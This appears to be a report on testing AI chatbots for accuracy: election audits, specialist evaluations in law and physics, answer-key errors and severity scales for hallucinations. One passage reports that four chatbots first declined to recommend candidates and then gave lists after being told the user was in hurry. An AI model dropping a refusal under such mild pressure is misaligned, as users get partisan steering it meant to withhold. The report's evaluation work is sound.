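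Citing official sources didn't guarantee a good answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on the voter questions and 38% of Gemini's.

These percentages probably understate how well the chatbots would do across the whole country, because De la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly for having rules that had recently changed or were in dispute.

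### Voter guides for an address in every county

The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county, to test whether they could work out what would be on a particular person's ballot. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) report checking more than 3,000 guides. One listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026.

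Every voter's ballot includes a House race, so each guide needed the right congressional district. The guides gave no district 48% of the time, and 22% of those that did give one were wrong. As shares of all guides, the results are:

- no district: 48%
- wrong district: 0.52 × 22% ≈ 11%
- right district: 0.52 × 78% ≈ 41%

An article in Futurism, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026), called the 48% an "error rate", but it is closer to an abstention rate. A guide that names no district is poor, but it doesn't lead anyone to look up candidates they can't vote for. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts only because they usually named no district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five.

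The US has a little over 3,100 counties, so each address seems to have gone to only one of the six chatbots. If so, some of the difference between chatbots could come from the addresses each one got. Sampling by county also gives a county of a few thousand people as much weight as Los Angeles County, so the 22% isn't the rate for a typical voter.

Other audits' headline figures have similar problems. The company Forum AI reported that four chatbots failed on 90% of election questions, but it counted problems with accuracy, bias or choice of sources as failures. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

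### Different answers on different days

The US audits described so far mostly recorded each answer at a single point in time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

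Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, but a chatbot could get a question wrong one day and right the next, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* indicates. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations.

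A test that asks each question once can't detect this kind of variation. Suppose a chatbot has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on any given day. A single run will probably record a correct answer, even though about 14 of 70 daily answers would be wrong.

Using more questions gives a better estimate of the overall error rate, but it doesn't show which answers are stable. For example, a chatbot that always gets the same 10 questions out of 100 wrong and one that has a 10% chance of getting each question wrong would both score about 90% on a single run. If a user gets a wrong answer and asks again, the first chatbot will repeat it, while the second will usually give a different answer, showing the user that something is wrong.

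De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model and language, and they advise treating differences between models as indicative. Grok's lead over Claude in English, 66% to 64%, is three answers out of 150, so a second run could easily reverse it. GPT-5.5's lead over Muse Spark is 42 answers, which is far too many to be explained by chance variation between runs.

Daily testing can't separate random variation in a model's wording from changes in the web pages it finds or in the product itself. Repeating each question several times within a few minutes would help, because the pages and the product are less likely to change in that time.

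Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that answers can also vary with the person asking. They can change during a conversation too. When NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races, all five declined at first. NPR then told them the user was in a hurry, and four produced lists within two or three prompts. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought this response and didn't represent ordinary use. The objection is fair if the result is used to estimate how often voters get such lists, but a test with one question per conversation would still have recorded five refusals.

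### Causes, reach and updates

An audit records what a chatbot answered but usually can't establish why, especially when the answer has no citation. Citations sometimes point to a possible source of an error. Schaul and Duncan found that ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district and cited a small website that had made the same mistake. The site's owner has since corrected it.

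In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of answers fully right, and the scores were close together, which de la Fuente and colleagues take as a sign that up-to-date information was hard to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was evidently available to some models. Several models could also share an error because they all learned the old rule in training. Running the same questions with search on and off, or giving the models the correct official page, would help separate these explanations.

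An audit also cannot show how many voters saw a wrong answer, because that depends on how many people asked each question, which only the companies know. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that 0.51% of US Claude.ai conversations in a one-week sample were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share at more than 5% on Election Day. Multiplying these shares by an audit's error rate would be wrong, because the audit's mix of questions may be very different from the users'. People were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote on judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent contests, but the Dewey Square audit concentrated on close races for major offices, which get far more news coverage.

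A count of wrong answers wouldn't show whether chatbots left voters worse informed, because people without a chatbot would have looked somewhere else. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, makes this point in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) and recommends comparing chatbots with ordinary search. An election audit could do this by giving some volunteers a chatbot and others a search engine, then comparing the accuracy of their answers.

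Results can also go out of date quickly. After the Post contacted the companies, Amazon paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT responds to such requests, so the published error rates for those two products may no longer have applied when readers saw them.

States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google AI's in autumn 2025. In a second round in early 2026, it found none in either. But around 2 February, partway through the audit, Google began replacing many of its written election answers with only a list of links. A list of links makes no claims about voting rules that could be wrong, so part of Google's improvement may have come from giving fewer written answers. The second round also covered three states instead of six, so the two rounds aren't directly comparable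 for ChatGPT either.

States United asked Google AI why the format had changed, and it gave reasons that included reducing hallucinations and making money from search. Its answer is poor evidence about Google's motives, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without any information about the company's decisions.

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring. For voting rules, that means updating the answer key as well as repeating the questions.

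## Specialists testing models in their own fields

Anyone can check a voting deadline against an official website, but it takes a specialist to tell whether an answer about a drug, a legal test or a laboratory method leaves out something important or describes a practice the field has abandoned. Specialists also know which questions people in their field need answered, whereas a question set built from documents covers whatever the documents happen to mention.

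### Faults that outsiders miss

Omissions are hard for an outsider to see because every sentence in the answer may be true. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), 12 physicists wrote 67 questions about cuprates, copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. One question asked for the evidence behind one theory of how cuprates behave. The physicists expected ten lines of evidence, and the best answers from six AI systems gave only a few. Graders using an answer key that required only one piece of evidence would have marked those answers correct. The systems are old (they included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5), but newer ones can fail in the same way.

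Outdated answers can also look sound. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer about abortion law from Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers. The answer applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but that case only described the old rule. Checking that the case existed would not have revealed the error.

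Some errors involve a single wrong concept. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) watched scientists mark answers about their own papers. One scientist asked a model what a diffractive optic is, and it replied that the device changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. These are all real optical processes, but the answer left out diffraction, which is how a diffractive optic works.

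### Ten experts in 2023

Peskoff and Stewart (2023) ran one of the first trials of this kind in *Credible Without Credit*, within months of ChatGPT's release. They recruited ten experts in fields including toxicology, quantum information, opera and ballroom dancing. Each expert wrote five common and five niche questions about their field. The experts then rated the answers from ChatGPT and from YouChat, a chatbot built for search, on separate five-point scales for coherence, conciseness, accuracy and sourcing.

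The ratings differed widely by criterion, so a single rating for quality would have hidden factual errors in well-written answers. Nearly all of the answers read well, averaging 4.5 for coherence and 4.2 for conciseness. For accuracy, 111 of the 200 answers received one of the top two ratings, 51 the middle one and 38 one of the bottom two. ChatGPT answered a toxicology question with causes of the wrong type of acidosis, and YouChat confused the waltz with the Viennese waltz. Only 30 answers scored above the minimum for sourcing.

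Answers to niche questions scored only 0.16 points lower for accuracy than answers to common ones, which seems to conflict with the evidence that models do worse on rare facts. This may be because some of the niche questions didn't require rare facts. One was whether a competitive dancer should seek the opinions of a wide variety of judges, which a model can answer sensibly from general knowledge. Specialists who want to test a model's knowledge of niche facts have to write questions that require those facts.

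The experts also applied different standards. ChatGPT said the New York-born soprano Maria Callas was not American, and YouChat said she was. The opera expert gave ChatGPT 1 out of 5 for accuracy and YouChat 2, although their answers were opposite. A neuroscientist gave full marks for accuracy to an answer citing a journal article that neither she nor the researchers could find. Peskoff and Stewart advise caution about the averages. Both chatbots are long out of date, and the trial's use of separate rating scales is now more useful than its scores.

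### Lawyers' research tools

Magesh and colleagues carried out a stricter test in law. They wrote or collected 202 queries and registered them publicly before running any, so they couldn't drop queries that the tools happened to answer well. The queries fell into four groups:

- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the court or the date
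- 22 questions based on a false premise
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it, and as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Their hallucination rate is a share of all answers, so it resembles this report's error rate, but it also includes correct answers whose citations don't support them.

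The legal research tool Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of queries, hallucinated on 17% and gave incomplete answers to about 18%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. GPT-4, without access to outside sources, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three legal tools searched a legal database before answering, which their makers had advertised as a way to avoid hallucinations.

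These products came out in late 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to the products lawyers use now. The marking scheme is still useful, but a specialist who cares about omissions needs to mark completeness separately. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as correct even if it only partly addressed the question, as long as everything in it was true. Under that rule, an answer giving three of the ten lines of evidence about cuprates could get full marks.

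### A list of errors drawn from scientists' comments

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built their list of error types from specialists' comments on a model's answers. Two scientists on the team asked the model 68 questions about their own papers, which covered aircraft noise and testing materials without damaging them, and commented on each answer. They and the model's developer then went through the comments and gave each fault a short label.

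This produced 49 labels. The scientists and the developer had 20 in common, while 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. In one case, the model described the testing of a microphone array accurately but left out the main early test, from which the engineers had learned most. The developer noted that the answer lacked crucial information. The scientist also recognised an error in the order of events. In three two-hour meetings, the full team merged the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories:

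- incorrect answers
- invented content
- incomplete answers
- misunderstood questions
- poor synthesis of several papers
- formatting problems
- technical failures of the system

Ten more scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center then tested the list. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers and described their reactions aloud as they first read the answers. They then reviewed the same answers using prompts based on the list. The table shows how many of the ten noticed certain errors unaided, and how many reported them only after the prompts.

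| Error | Unaided | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Misread what the paper said | 10 | 0 |
| Got details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The scientists were good at noticing substantive errors but poor at noticing invented citation details, even though the papers were their own. The only one who noticed these unaided had seen a mistake in their own name. (The paper's table gives eight as the prompted total, but its text names only five scientists.) Like the neuroscientist in 2023, the scientists seem to have concentrated on the science and paid little attention to the references.

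The prompts may not explain all of the improvement, because the scientists always used them on a second reading. A fairer test would give half of the scientists a second reading without prompts. The error counts are also a poor guide to current chatbots. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that the team could run on its own computers, and it received only selected sentences from each paper. The error categories should stay useful for longer than the counts, since a newer model can still answer the wrong question or leave out the main point.

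One of these faults, giving accurate information that doesn't answer the question, is particularly easy to miss when marking against an answer key. A scientist who asked how diffractive optics are made got an answer about their properties and uses, and commented that "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked."

The NASA sessions are closer to ordinary use than a list of short questions is, but the scientists were evaluating the answers rather than relying on them for their work, and someone with a deadline would probably check them less.

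### Checklists for long answers

Many professional questions call for a recommendation, and more than one recommendation could be good. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 such questions about European business. The researchers work for Sovrano AI, a company that recruited 47 people with experience in finance, marketing, product or general management to write the questions. Each question describes, in about 200 words, a situation based on a case its writer had worked on. The writer also made a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer would do. For a staffing decision in Germany, for example, the answer might need to include consulting the works council, which represents employees.

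Two experts marked every answer without knowing which model had written it. They checked the answer against the checklist and scored it from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, such as reasoning and fit with local rules. An answer "solved" the question if its scores averaged at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist.

| Answers from | Solved | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 61.9% |
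| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 37.8% |
| Human experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 94.9% |

The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks. The human answers covered nearly all the points on the checklists, but each came from the person who had written the question and its checklist. A fairer comparison would use answers from experts who hadn't seen the checklist.

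The way the questions were selected also lowered the models' scores. Before accepting a question, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answer it. If Haiku's answers met more than 60% of the checklist, the author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. Passing took about 30 attempts on average. An author could pass by making the problem harder or by adding checklist points that few people would think to include. Fable 5 therefore scored 56.9% on questions adjusted until a weaker model scored 60% or less, and it could do much better on the questions that executives ask.

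The models also had no web search or other tools. Even so, they tended to do relatively well on fit with local rules and worst on reasoning, so knowledge of local institutions doesn't appear to have been their main weakness in this test.

### Testing a model on one's own life

A specialist test can be as small as one person asking one question. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the answers himself. Monperrus is a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm. He has enough of a public record for models to have some information about him, but he is not famous. He knows of nobody else with his name, so a wrong fact is unlikely to come from confusing him with someone else.

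The paper's abstract gives the number of models as 29, but its full results list 33. Thirteen made no factual errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, at least ten. Many of the errors would look plausible to a stranger. Models gave the wrong year for his doctorate, placed him at universities where he had never worked and credited him with awards he had never won. One listed photography among his interests.

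The scores count errors but not correct facts, which favours models that write little. GPT-5-nano gave the shortest response and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b gave the longest and made the most errors. Monperrus lists six of the 13 error-free models as using first-person phrases such as "I don't have", so some of them may have partly abstained. Another model replied that it knew of no widely recognised person with that name, which Monperrus agrees is true but counts as a different kind of failure. The test would be more informative if it also reported the number of correct facts.

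Monperrus describes his knowledge of his own life as perfect ground truth. That is nearly right for where he studied, but people misremember dates, so a CV or certificate is a better source for those. The bigger limit is that testing models on one biography gives little evidence of how they perform on other people, let alone other subjects. Unlike most people, a researcher has a publication list and a university web page.

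The same approach works for anything a person knows first-hand, such as a paper they wrote, the history of their workplace or the rules of a club they run. It takes about an hour and can show that a model invents details about such things. Finding no invented details is much weaker evidence that the model is reliable, because the result may depend on that one subject or on that day's response.

### When the specialist is wrong

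Specialists make mistakes too, and a mistake in the answer key counts against every model that gets the question right. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a Russian language model, describes a good way to find such mistakes. For its medicine and law questions, one expert wrote each question and its answer, and a second answered the question without seeing the first expert's answer. If the two disagreed, a third reviewed the question and changed the wording or the answer where necessary.

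This process corrected about 20% of the original entries. Many of the corrections dealt with an ambiguity or a missing condition, so the 20% better reflects how often a question that seemed clear to its author needed more work than how often experts were wrong about their field. The method can't catch an error that both experts share, such as recommending a treatment they learned before the guidelines changed. Checking the answer against a dated source would help.

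The alternative is to recheck the answer key only when a model disagrees with it. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *TheoPhysEval* with 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. They first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong, but when they checked with the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the physicists corrected these, all the disputed answers proved right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

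Such errors are common in physics tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists, mostly at Yale, review six widely used sets. They classified 308 faults:

- 194 in the question or its reference answer
- 95 in the marking
- 19 in the model's answer

In one marking error, a program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6*P*/18. One of the faulty questions didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

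Rechecking only the disputed answers has a drawback, because it can raise a model's score but hardly ever lower it. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. They removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had scored nothing on those 86, removing them would have raised its score to about 82% without any other change:

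47.3% × 202 / 116 ≈ 82%

Removing faulty questions is right, but checking only those the model failed may miss others, including some where its answer matched a wrong key. Ansari and colleagues reviewed all 50 questions in another set, on the theory of solids and similar materials, regardless of how the model had answered. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Because the review covered every question, this rise is stronger evidence that the original keys were poor.

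Reviewers who can see the model's answer may also be swayed by a convincing argument for it, which can't happen to a second expert who answers blind. The two methods work well together, with experts answering blind before the test and reviewers examining disputes after it.

When a strong model keeps disagreeing with the answer key on a physics problem, its answer is worth checking carefully, because it may have worked out the problem correctly. A model can't work out a niche fact such as which county a farm was in, so a disagreement there is much more likely to be the model's mistake, and the specialist should check the record to settle it.

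### Small samples, hard questions and cost

Specialists' time is scarce, so most of these tests are small. If a model gets 16 of 20 questions right, its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. Adding questions narrows that range, but three colleagues who write ten questions each will usually cover the field better than one person who writes thirty, because one person's questions reflect that person's interests. With a small set, a description of each error is often more useful than the score.

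Specialists also enjoy finding questions that a model gets wrong, and people remember and share them. A set of such questions shows how a model fails but not how often. The remedy is to fix the list of questions before testing any model, as Magesh and colleagues did, and then report every result. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for the hardest problems they could devise but did not remove the ones that models could solve. Yandex looked for errors, but it used answers from several models so that the questions wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. Specialists who want to look for failures can list those questions separately and exclude them from the overall score.

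Disagreement between markers is harder to remove. In EuroExec, the correlation between two experts' scores for the same answer was 0.29 on the five qualities and 0.52 on the checklist, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Experts evidently agree more easily on specific points than on general quality, so a checklist should count for most of the score. Where specialists disagree because the evidence is unsettled, the answer key should require both sides.

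Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of disagreement between markers. Arnal and colleagues got much the same ranking of models on EuroExec whether they used the ten harshest markers or the ten most lenient. They estimate that about 100 questions would usually have been enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking. In a test with only 30 questions, one unusually strict marker could change the result.

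The cost can be very high. One expert needed about five hours to mark the six answers to a EuroExec question, and two experts marked each set:

413 questions × 2 experts × 5 hours = 4,130 hours

With 100 questions, the same work would have taken about 1,000 hours. Short factual questions take far less time to mark, so it makes sense to reserve long answers for what short questions can't test.

A judge model can do some of the marking, but its scores need checking. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with individual EuroExec experts about the order of the answers more closely than the experts agreed with each other, but it exaggerated the differences. On the five qualities, it gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54 and Mistral Large 2.72, compared with the experts' 4.14 and 3.04. Judge models can also find errors that a specialist has already listed. Given a list of the mistakes in the Monperrus biographies,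 Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of them with very few false alarms. It could not find mistakes that weren't on the list, so a person still has to read at least a sample of new answers in full.

### A protocol for one specialist

The steps below suit someone with a few days to spare and a colleague or two willing to help.

1. Collect 30 questions from recent work, such as emails from clients, patients or students. Make about ten of them routine and the rest niche. Don't try any of them on a chatbot yet.
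2. Write the answer to each question, with its source and the date on which it was correct. List the points that a good answer must include and any mistake that would make it unacceptable.
3. Ask a colleague to answer the questions without seeing the key. Where the answers differ, ask a third person to help decide, then correct the key, reword the question or drop it.
4. Fix the list. Put each question to each chatbot in a new conversation with its usual settings, and record the date, the model and whether web search was on. Repeat five of the questions to see whether the answers change.
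5. Have someone else remove the chatbots' names and shuffle the answers.
6. Read each answer once and note anything wrong. Then read it again with a list of prompts. Does it answer the question asked? Has it left out a required point? Is anything out of date? Are the terms, figures and names real?
7. Open every source the answer cites and check that it supports the claim.
8. Mark each answer as correct, partial, wrong or an abstention. Record completeness and sourcing separately, and note what could happen if someone relied on each mistake, so that it can be graded for severity later.
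9. Ask the colleague to mark a third of the answers independently. Discuss the differences, but keep both sets of marks.
10. Recheck the key wherever a model disagreed with it, and recheck an equal number of answers marked correct.
11. Report the number of answers in each category for every chatbot, with the routine and niche questions shown separately. Include the questions that every model got right.

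With three chatbots, this gives 90 answers, plus the repeats. At ten minutes each, marking the 90 would take one person 15 hours, and the colleague's share would take another five hours. Someone with only an afternoon could use ten questions and one chatbot, but should still write the answer key first and have a colleague answer blind.

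## Recording how serious each error is

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets ten wrong. A specialist scores every wrong answer, from 0.5 for a trivial slip to 4 for an answer that is mostly made up. The first model's ten errors all score 1.0. The second model has eight errors at 0.5 and two at 3.0. Both have an error rate of 10%, and the average score of their errors is also the same:

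(8 × 0.5 + 2 × 3.0) / 10 = 1.0

Only the second model made grave errors, but readers can't see this from the count or the average. They need the number of errors at each level of seriousness. The 0 to 3 score for references and the share of voting answers that could mislead a voter both partly provide this information.

### Distance, invention and harm

An error can be serious because the answer is far from the truth, because the model made a lot of it up, or because someone who acted on it would come to harm. Severity scales often mix these, although an error can be serious in one way and minor in another, as three wrong answers from earlier in this report show.

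| Wrong answer | Distance from the truth | Invention | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Arizona voter has until 10 November to fix a ballot signature (the deadline is 8 November) | Two days | None, since the date follows from the old rule | The voter may lose their vote |
| The researcher Martin Monperrus is interested in photography | Hard to measure | The whole claim | Almost none |
| The farm in *Loveless v. Diehl* was in Polk County (it was in Faulkner County) | The wrong county | Little, since Polk County is real | A lost quiz point, or a wasted trip to the wrong courthouse |

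Harm also depends on who is asking and why, as the farm shows. Distance and invention don't.

### The ERRORQUAKE scale

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) applied a detailed severity scale to 21 open-weight models. The benchmark has 10,000 questions in eight subjects, including law, history and finance, at five levels of difficulty. A language model wrote all the questions, and the hardest include trap questions meant to get models to make up answers and state them confidently. Two judge models scored each answer against a reference answer, and no model judged its own answers. If the two scores were within one point of each other, the final score was their average. Otherwise, a third judge scored the answer, and the final score was the middle of the three.

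| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Correct and complete | |
| 0.5 | Trivial imprecision | A date off by one where it doesn't matter |
| 1.0 | A wrong detail in an essentially correct answer | A wrong middle name |
| 1.5 | A wrong claim that might lead to a modestly wrong conclusion | |
| 2.0 | A wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on | The wrong year for a major event |
| 2.5 | Several wrong claims, or one that is central to the question | |
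| 3.0 | An answer built around a wrong claim | The wrong law cited |
| 3.5 | A confident invention in one part of the answer | |
| 4.0 | A largely invented answer with no sign of doubt | A court case that doesn't exist |

The lower levels mostly depend on whether the error would mislead a reader, but the top two depend on whether the model invented something. An invented hobby would therefore score 3.5, while a wrong ballot deadline would probably score 2.5 or 3.0. A real law that doesn't apply could also harm a client more than an invented one, because a lawyer who looks up the invented law will find nothing.

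This mixture affects one of Wang's findings. Three raters sorted errors by cause and classed none of the mildest errors as fabrications, compared with 39% of those in the highest band. Wang concludes that severe errors differ in kind from mild ones. They may, but part of the pattern follows from the definitions, because the scale reserves its top levels for fabrication.

### What the slope b measures

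Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, and seismologists describe how quickly the numbers fall with a formula that Wang borrows for errors:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

N is the number of errors with a score of at least m, a reflects how many errors there are overall, and b is how quickly errors become rarer as the score rises. If b is 1, N falls to a tenth with each extra point. If b is 0.5, it falls to about a third. When b is low, a larger share of a model's errors are grave, but the model doesn't necessarily make more grave errors.

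Wang estimates b only from errors at or above a cut-off score, which a program chooses separately for each model:

b = 0.434 / (average score of those errors − cut-off + 0.25)

In 85 of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 models, the two models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes (the 95% confidence intervals for b didn't overlap). The error rate counts every answer with a score above 0, including those with only a trivial slip. Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. Both made some error in about 58.6% of answers, but DeepSeek's slope was 0.655 and Ministral's was 1.122, which suggests that DeepSeek's errors were more often grave.

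### Testing the 85 pairs

Direct counts do not support that reading. The table gives the number of errors at or above each score for the two models. These numbers are calculated from Wang's published rates for an earlier set of 4,000 questions, which has the same slopes.

| Score of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 599 | 831 |
| 2.0 | 277 | 399 |
| 2.5 | 44 | 73 |
| 3.0 | 17 | 17 |
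| 3.5 | 2 | 3 |

DeepSeek made no more errors than Ministral at any of these levels. The slopes differ so much mainly because the program set different cut-offs, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral in the full results. With a cut-off of 1.5 for both, the slopes are 0.81 and 0.80.

The slope can also miss a real difference. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B both made errors in about 60% of answers, and their slopes are close, at 1.00 and 1.05. But Llama had 39 errors with a score of 3.0 or more in about 4,000 answers, and Qwen had 13.

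The figure of 85 pairs also depends on who scored the answers. It comes from what Wang calls human-consensus scoring, while judge models alone gave 31. Three people scored a sample of 519 answers from 15 models. The paper also mentions human scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix it cites for them reports only judge-model results. Scoring that many answers at 30 seconds each would take one person more than 1,500 hours. The figure of 31 is therefore better documented.

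On the sample of 519, the human raters agreed well. Wang's coefficient of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for the average of the three raters' scores but only 0.545 for the average of two judge models' scores. The judges were also too harsh. An expert reviewed 340 answers that they had scored 2.0 and found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. The published rates from a pilot with 100 answers imply that the judges gave nine answers a score of 3.0 or more and that the human rater agreed on two of them.

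The judges were harsher on some models than on others, which distorts comparisons. The share of 2.0 scores that were too high ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the model. The second judge also failed to score many answers from small models. Only 95 of 4,000 answers from Phi-3.5-mini have two scores, which may be why it appears to make half as many errors as DeepSeek-V3.2. Comparisons that involve the smallest models are best ignored.

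Two further checks give reason to doubt the slope itself. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and with five levels the correlation was 0.16. Wang concludes that testers must use all nine levels. But the human rater in the pilot could reliably tell apart only six, so a ranking that depends on finer distinctions is unreliable.

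The link with model size also depends on the choice of cut-off. Larger models tended to have lower slopes with the program's cut-offs (a correlation of −0.56 among 14 models of conventional design), but higher slopes with a fixed cut-off of 1.5 (+0.84). Wang argues that both correlations are real, because the two methods describe different parts of the scale. Even so, they don't show that larger models make worse errors.

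The simpler claim, that models with similar error rates can make different numbers of grave errors, still holds. For each pair of models with similar error rates, Wang compared the share of answers that scored 3.0 or more. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Wang found significant differences in 58 pairs. This test does not depend on a slope, although it still relies on the judges' scores. In the full results, for example, Gemma-3-4B had 371 errors with a score of 3.0 or more and Mistral-Small-24B had 41, although both made some error in about 56% of answers. Gemma-3-4B is one of the smallest models in the study, so missing second scores may explain part of this ninefold gap.

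Grave errors are also hard to predict from small ones. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to forecast how many answers to hard questions would score 3.0 or more. The forecast was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number for only four of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. Testers therefore have to measure grave errors on niche questions directly.

### Whether judge models rate errors as people do

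A judge model that is too harsh but ranks errors correctly would still be useful. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this ranking in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), using descriptions of pictures, such as a man in a yellow top playing tennis. They changed one Chinese character at a time, so that the man became a woman or a boy, or the top became purple or became a coat. 25 students and four models rated the faulty descriptions from 0 to 100, with lower ratings for worse errors.

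The table compares ratings for three kinds of error with ratings for an error in age, all from raters who saw a correct description instead of the picture.

| Error | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −25 | −8 | −16 | −22 |
| Colour of clothing | −12 | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| Type of clothing | +8 | +9 | +8 | +3 |

The students and all four models ranked gender errors as the worst and clothing-type errors as the mildest. The students treated a wrong colour as clearly worse than a wrong age, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 treated the two as about equal. Only ByteDance's Doubao put all four errors in the same order as the students, and most of its differences between errors were too small to be statistically significant.

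Each model's ratings correlated fairly well with people's (0.72 to 0.78), but these correlations don't show the disagreement about colour. Three of the four models shared that disagreement, so averaging their scores would not remove it. Testers should therefore compare people's ratings with those of judge models separately for each kind of error, such as wrong dates, wrong names and omissions.

The study is a limited guide to severity because the students rated the quality of a description and had no reason to think about harm. People's rankings also vary with the set-up. In a 2020 experiment that Sun and colleagues adapted, people rated colour errors as the worst and age errors as the mildest. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

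### Grading errors by harm to patients

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical definition of a serious error for medicine. An error is major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. Because the rule depends on an error's possible consequences, a small change in wording, such as leaving "not" out of a treatment plan, can be a major error.

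The researchers had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked each note for claims the transcript didn't support and relevant details the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| Error | Total | Major | Share that were major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences in the notes | 191 | 84 | 44% |
| Transcript sentences left out | 1,712 | 286 | 16.7% |

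Asgari and colleagues emphasise that unsupported claims were much more likely than omissions to be major errors. But omissions were so much more common that they made up more than three-quarters of all major errors. Checking only for false statements would have missed most of the errors that could affect a patient.

Separating major from minor errors also helped the researchers choose between prompts. One revised prompt produced slightly more unsupported claims than the original, but most were minor, and it reduced both major and minor omissions. Counting hallucinations alone would have made that prompt look worse than the original.

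For major errors, the framework then grades the possible harm by how bad the injury would be and how many patients it would affect.

| Injury | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent disability | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe injury with a quick recovery | Considerable | Major |
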